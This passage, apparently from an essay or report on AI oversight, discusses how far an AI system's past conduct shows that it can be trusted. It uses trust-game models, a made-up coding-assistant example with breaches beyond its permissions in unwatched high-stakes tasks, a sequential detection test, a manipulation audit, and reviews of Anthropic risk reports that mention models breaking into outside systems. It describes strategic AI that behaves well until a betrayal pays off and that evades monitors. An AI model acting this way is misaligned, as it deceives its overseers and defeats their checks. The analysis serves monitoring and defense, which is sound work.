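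A patient trustee can defeat gradually rising stakes by behaving well until the stakes are highest. In the running example, where the temptation grows in proportion to the stake, such a trustee always has a reason to wait as long as the stakes keep rising. Good behaviour at lower stakes is then weak evidence of behaviour at the highest stake, so the overseer should set that stake according to the loss it could bear. Holding the stakes level for long, unpredictable periods may help, because a system then can't count on a better opportunity later. Raising the stakes gradually also works badly when the end is announced, because the value of continuing the relationship shrinks as the stakes grow. Kartal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a known last round in which successful partners began with high wages and high effort.

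### How much of the record to keep

Duffy and colleagues, and Liu and Skrzypacz, point out that a trustee can clear a short record by behaving well until an old betrayal drops out of it. Storage is cheap, so an overseer has little reason to discard any of the record.

A long record may cover several versions of a system, because developers retrain and replace models. Good conduct by one version is only indirect evidence about the next. An overseer who adds together the tasks of five versions gets a larger *n*, and so a lower 3/*n* bound, but that bound describes the five versions combined rather than the current version. It is safer to restart the count with each version and use the old record to set the starting estimate.

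### Reading a trust trajectory

A trust trajectory records how much trust an overseer extended over time and how the system treated that trust. To check whether the system is building trust in order to betray it, the overseer should plot its conduct against the main triggers of betrayal in the models: how much is at stake, how much longer the interaction will last, and how closely the system is observed.

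Suppose a coding assistant completes 240 tasks in a month. A breach is any action beyond its permissions, however small. In "watched" tasks, the assistant has reason to think somebody will review its work. In "unwatched" tasks, it has no such reason, but the overseer keeps full logs.

| | Watched | Unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Low stake | 1 breach in 100 tasks | 1 breach in 80 tasks |
| High stake | 0 breaches in 40 tasks | 3 breaches in 20 tasks |

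The overall breach rate of 2.1% is normal for an assistant that slips in 2% of tasks, but three of the five breaches fall in the smallest group, which has 20 tasks. At a steady rate of 2%, a group that size would have three or more breaches only 0.7% of the time. Because the overseer picked the worst of four groups, a fairer figure is about 3%.

The overseer can notice such a change while it is happening by running a sequential test, which updates a score after every task and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold, here 100. The test compares two guesses made in advance: that the breach rate is still 2%, and that it has risen to 20%. The score starts at 1 and never falls below 1. A breach is ten times as likely under the second guess, so it multiplies the score by 10. A clean task multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

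| High-stake unwatched task | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Clean | 1 |
| 9 | Breach | 10 |
| 10–13 | Clean | 4.4 |
| 14 | Breach | 44 |
| 15–16 | Clean | 30 |
| 17 | Breach | 296 (alarm) |

With the alarm set at 100, a system that hasn't changed will on average complete at least 100 tasks before a false alarm. In this example the true average is well over 1,000, because only two breaches in a row or several close together set off the alarm. A lower setting would catch a change sooner but raise more false alarms. If the breach rate rose to 20%, the alarm would typically go off after 15 to 20 tasks and about three breaches.

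The same test on all 240 tasks together would probably have missed the change. Twelve clean tasks are enough to cancel one breach, and with the tasks evenly mixed, the three breaches would have been dozens of tasks apart.

Suppose the assistant also learned after task 12 that a new version would soon replace it. One breach came in the 12 tasks before that and two in the eight after. If three breaches fell at random among the 20 tasks, at least two would land in the last eight about a third of the time, so this pattern is only weak evidence that the assistant was responding to its approaching replacement.

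A record of good behaviour should show both what was true and what the system had reason to believe. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The stakes were high, but a model that believed its instructions would have thought they were low.

A sequential test suits a trustee that betrays a little at a time, like those in Pei's model. It doesn't help against one that behaves perfectly until a key round and then takes everything, because the first breach is also the one that matters. Against such a trustee, the most useful part of the plot may be an empty region, which shows what kind of task is missing from the record. If the record contains no unwatched, high-stakes tasks in which the trustee had no future to protect, the overseer has no direct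 evidence of how it would behave in them, however many other tasks the record contains.

### Auditing what a system does to its users

An overseer can also check users' behaviour for signs that a system is exploiting them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose this for systems that decide when users receive rewards. They studied tasks in which a program steers a player towards one of two options by choosing when each gives a reward, as in the experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues.

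Their method fits a neural network with only four internal units to a log of each user's choices and rewards. It then looks for the network's fixed points, which are the preferences a user would settle at if the same choice and result kept repeating. The audit tracks the fixed point for repeatedly choosing a particular option and getting nothing. If that preference drifts outside the range found among people nobody is steering, the auditor treats the drift as a sign of manipulation.

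In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under an adversarial program (p < 0.001). If these numbers are log-odds, as the units elsewhere in the results suggest, the preference for one option rose from about 44% to 75%. The fixed points for rewarded choices didn't shift significantly (p = 0.396), so the program seems to have worked mainly by changing how players responded to getting nothing. In a second task, where players responded to some signals and held back on others, the fixed point for holding back also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013).

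George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. That accounts for about 36% of the variation, which is enough to identify groups at higher risk but not to predict one person's susceptibility well. The researchers suggest that monitors could detect drift before it visibly affects behaviour.

This method would be valuable to an overseer because it requires no access to the system's intentions. But an auditor needs a reference group of unmanipulated users, which may not exist for a product that everybody uses in the same form. Preferences can also drift because the options have changed. And the method has not yet been tested in a trust game, where a fair trustee and an exploitative one may both begin with generous repayments. The two could have similar effects on an investor early on, and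 a later betrayal might need only one round.

### What past conduct counted for in a real review

Developers already use past conduct as evidence about whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in these two, because the company trained the earlier models in similar ways and saw no such misalignment in them. Anthropic (2026) had also listed experience with prior models as evidence in a risk assessment that April.

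This argument depends on another claim in the report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch them. Finding nothing is weaker evidence if a model can evade monitoring. If the chance that a model is strategic again starts at 10%, finding nothing cuts it to 1.1% when monitoring would have exposed a strategic model nine times in ten, but only to 8.2% when monitoring would have exposed one only one time in five.

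For reversible threats, the report's case for catching harmful behaviour inside the company also assumes that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts. That is plausible for a model with a persistent bad habit, but much less plausible for a strategic trustee, which would save its betrayal for one occasion.

Anthropic lists some of these doubts itself, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also became less confident. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

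METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they audited the company's argument rather than the transcripts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

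Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

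Earlier reviews had given past conduct more weight. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on experience with previous models and partly on limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognise them. METR also warned that problems like those already found might remain undetected. Anthropic had not yet discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into an outside system in January.

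If we think a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, its good conduct is weak evidence about its character. A model that couldn't carry out a profitable betrayal would build up a clean record whatever its type, like a trustee in the early rounds of the eight-round equilibrium. An overseer would therefore have to judge a more capable successor on new evidence.
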